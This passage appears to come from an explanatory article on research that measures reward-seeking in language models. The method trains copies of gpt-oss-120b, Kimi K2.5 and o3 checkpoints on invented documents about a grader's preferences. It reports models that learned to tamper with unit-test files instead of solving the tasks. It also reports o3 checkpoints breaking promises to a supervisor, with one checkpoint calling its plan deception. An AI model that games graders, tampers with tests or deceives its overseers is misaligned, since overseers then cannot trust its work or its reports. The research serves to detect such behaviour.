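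The documents describe only preferences and never show a model acting on them, because a model could copy that behaviour without following the grader. The researchers also tested quotation marks and error handling. Besides users, they set the grader against OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law, which they expected to have little influence. To average over features, they converted each rate r to log-odds, log[r / (1 − r)], because a rate already near 0% or 100% can move little further in that direction.

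### Checks on models with known aims

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights. They trained one to please the grader, one to please the user and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each version's gaps were in favour of the party it was trained to please. For example, the version trained to please the grader had a gap of 81 points when the grader's preference conflicted with the user's.

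On three other sets of programming tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader over the user. The researchers attribute this to the original model's lean towards the grader and to the version's training, which was the least effective of the three. Compared with the original model, the version had still moved towards the user on every set. The method therefore seems better for comparing two versions of a model than for identifying one model's aim from a single gap.

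Training on the documents also weakened the aims the researchers had planted. In a separate test with conflicting instructions, the three versions followed their planted aim in 67% to 72% of cases before this training and 37% to 46% afterwards. They still followed it about three times as often as they followed either of the other two parties. The copies the researchers test can therefore differ from the original model in more than their beliefs.

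A second check used models from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Redwood had rewarded them for writing programs that passed unit tests, and they had learned to edit the test files instead of solving the problems. The mean gap in the grader's favour was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the test-tampering version. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, the gaps were 2 and 15 points. Redwood had separately got the impression that the training had affected gpt-oss-120b more strongly.

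These means are taken over the three opposing parties and cover only comprehensions on the short Python tasks. The other two style features showed the same trend on those tasks. The gaps were generally larger on other tasks too, except for Kimi K2.5 on one set. The documents never mentioned tampering with tests, so this training seems to have made the models more responsive to what graders reward in general.

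### Results for the o3 training run

The main results come from four checkpoints, or saved versions, of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, taken from a training run that aimed at capabilities and left out safety training. The researchers trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three style features, six pairings of the four parties and two directions. They tested the copies on 14 sets of programming tasks.

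Averaged over all 14 sets, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early to the late checkpoint against every opposing party. Gaps between other parties, such as users and EU law, changed much less. The growth wasn't uniform, and the gap between grader and user probably shrank on tasks that combined programming with an ethical dilemma.

The researchers take this as evidence that the change was specific to the grader. The comparison isn't decisive, because the gap would stay near zero even if later checkpoints responded more strongly to both users and EU law, as long as the two responses were about equal.

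Later checkpoints recalled the documents more often in their written reasoning. To allow for this, the researchers repeated the comparison using only runs in which the model recalled the preferences correctly. The average gap still grew, but on ten of the task sets this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's runs. The researchers also suggest, but did not run, a comparison with Python's official style guide to test whether later checkpoints favour the grader in particular or anything closely connected with code.

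Another experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. In the documents for one copy, the grader rewards finishing a task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The documents for the other copy reverse these preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a file-editing tool, although it couldn't finish the task without one. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

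| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it was given any documents. The belief that the grader rewards honesty caused the large change, cutting broken promises to 9% even though the leadership in those documents preferred completion. Builders who tested only the copy with that belief might have concluded that the model was reliably honest.

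With the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its starting point. The researchers suspect that so much text about honesty made promises more prominent to the model. This could have lowered both rates in each row, but it doesn't readily explain why they differ so much at the late checkpoint. In a second test, where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports, the difference was again small at the early checkpoint and large at the late one.

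### Sources of error in the measurement

The method works only if the model believes the invented documents. Højmark and colleagues searched the models' written reasoning and found no clear case of doubt, but a model may not write down its doubts. More capable models might recognise that the beliefs are false and suppress the behaviour that would reveal their aims.

A gap of zero is also hard to interpret. The researchers revised the documents and training recipe many times to get reliable results, so a gap of zero on a new model might only mean that the recipe failed. Models could often state the new facts when asked but didn't always use them in a task. On the promise-keeping tasks, for example, Kimi K2.5 mentioned what it had learned about error handling in only about 1% of runs, and its error handling hardly changed.

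Each reported rate comes from a single trained copy. When the researchers repeated one setting five times, the final rates were between 82% and 86%. The repetitions used an earlier recipe, and any two shared more than 80% of their documents, so the true variation is probably larger.

Most of the tests were short programming tasks, where it is often easy to guess what a grader checks. The same model may rely on other cues in ordinary conversation. The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from one run of one model.

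None of the o3 checkpoints is a released product, and the researchers didn't measure how safety training would have changed the checkpoints' gaps. But the unmodified gpt-oss-120b, which is a released model, also leaned towards the grader. The researchers cite related evidence from Anthropic, where a monitor of internal activations found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8. Awareness alone isn't reward-seeking, since a model can know about its grader without following it.

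### From graders to a classifier's concept

To run a similar test on the strawberry classifier, the builders would need a model that can learn from text as well as images. They could train one copy on documents in which the labeller accepts marzipan strawberries but the builders want them rejected, and a second copy on documents in which the labeller rejects them but the builders want them accepted. If the first copy called marzipan a strawberry much more often than the second, the model's answers would depend on its beliefs about the labeller. A model using the intended concept should reject marzipan in both cases, unless the documents persuaded it that the builders use "strawberry" to include marzipan ones.

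A classifier could have a gap of zero without having learned the intended concept, because an observer-dependent concept needn't involve any beliefs about an observer. For example, a classifier might reject replicas only if they have a visible seam, and new beliefs about the labeller wouldn't affect that rule. This classifier isn't reward-seeking by the researchers' definition, but it still gets every seamless replica wrong.

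The o3 results are therefore most relevant to systems that can reason about who will judge their answers. They fit Yudkowsky's expectation that the problem may grow as a system learns more about the later parts of the causal chain. But they show only how a model behaves, and a model can have the right concept without acting on it. In one transcript the researchers chose as an illustration, the late checkpoint described its plan as deception, then broke its promise anyway.
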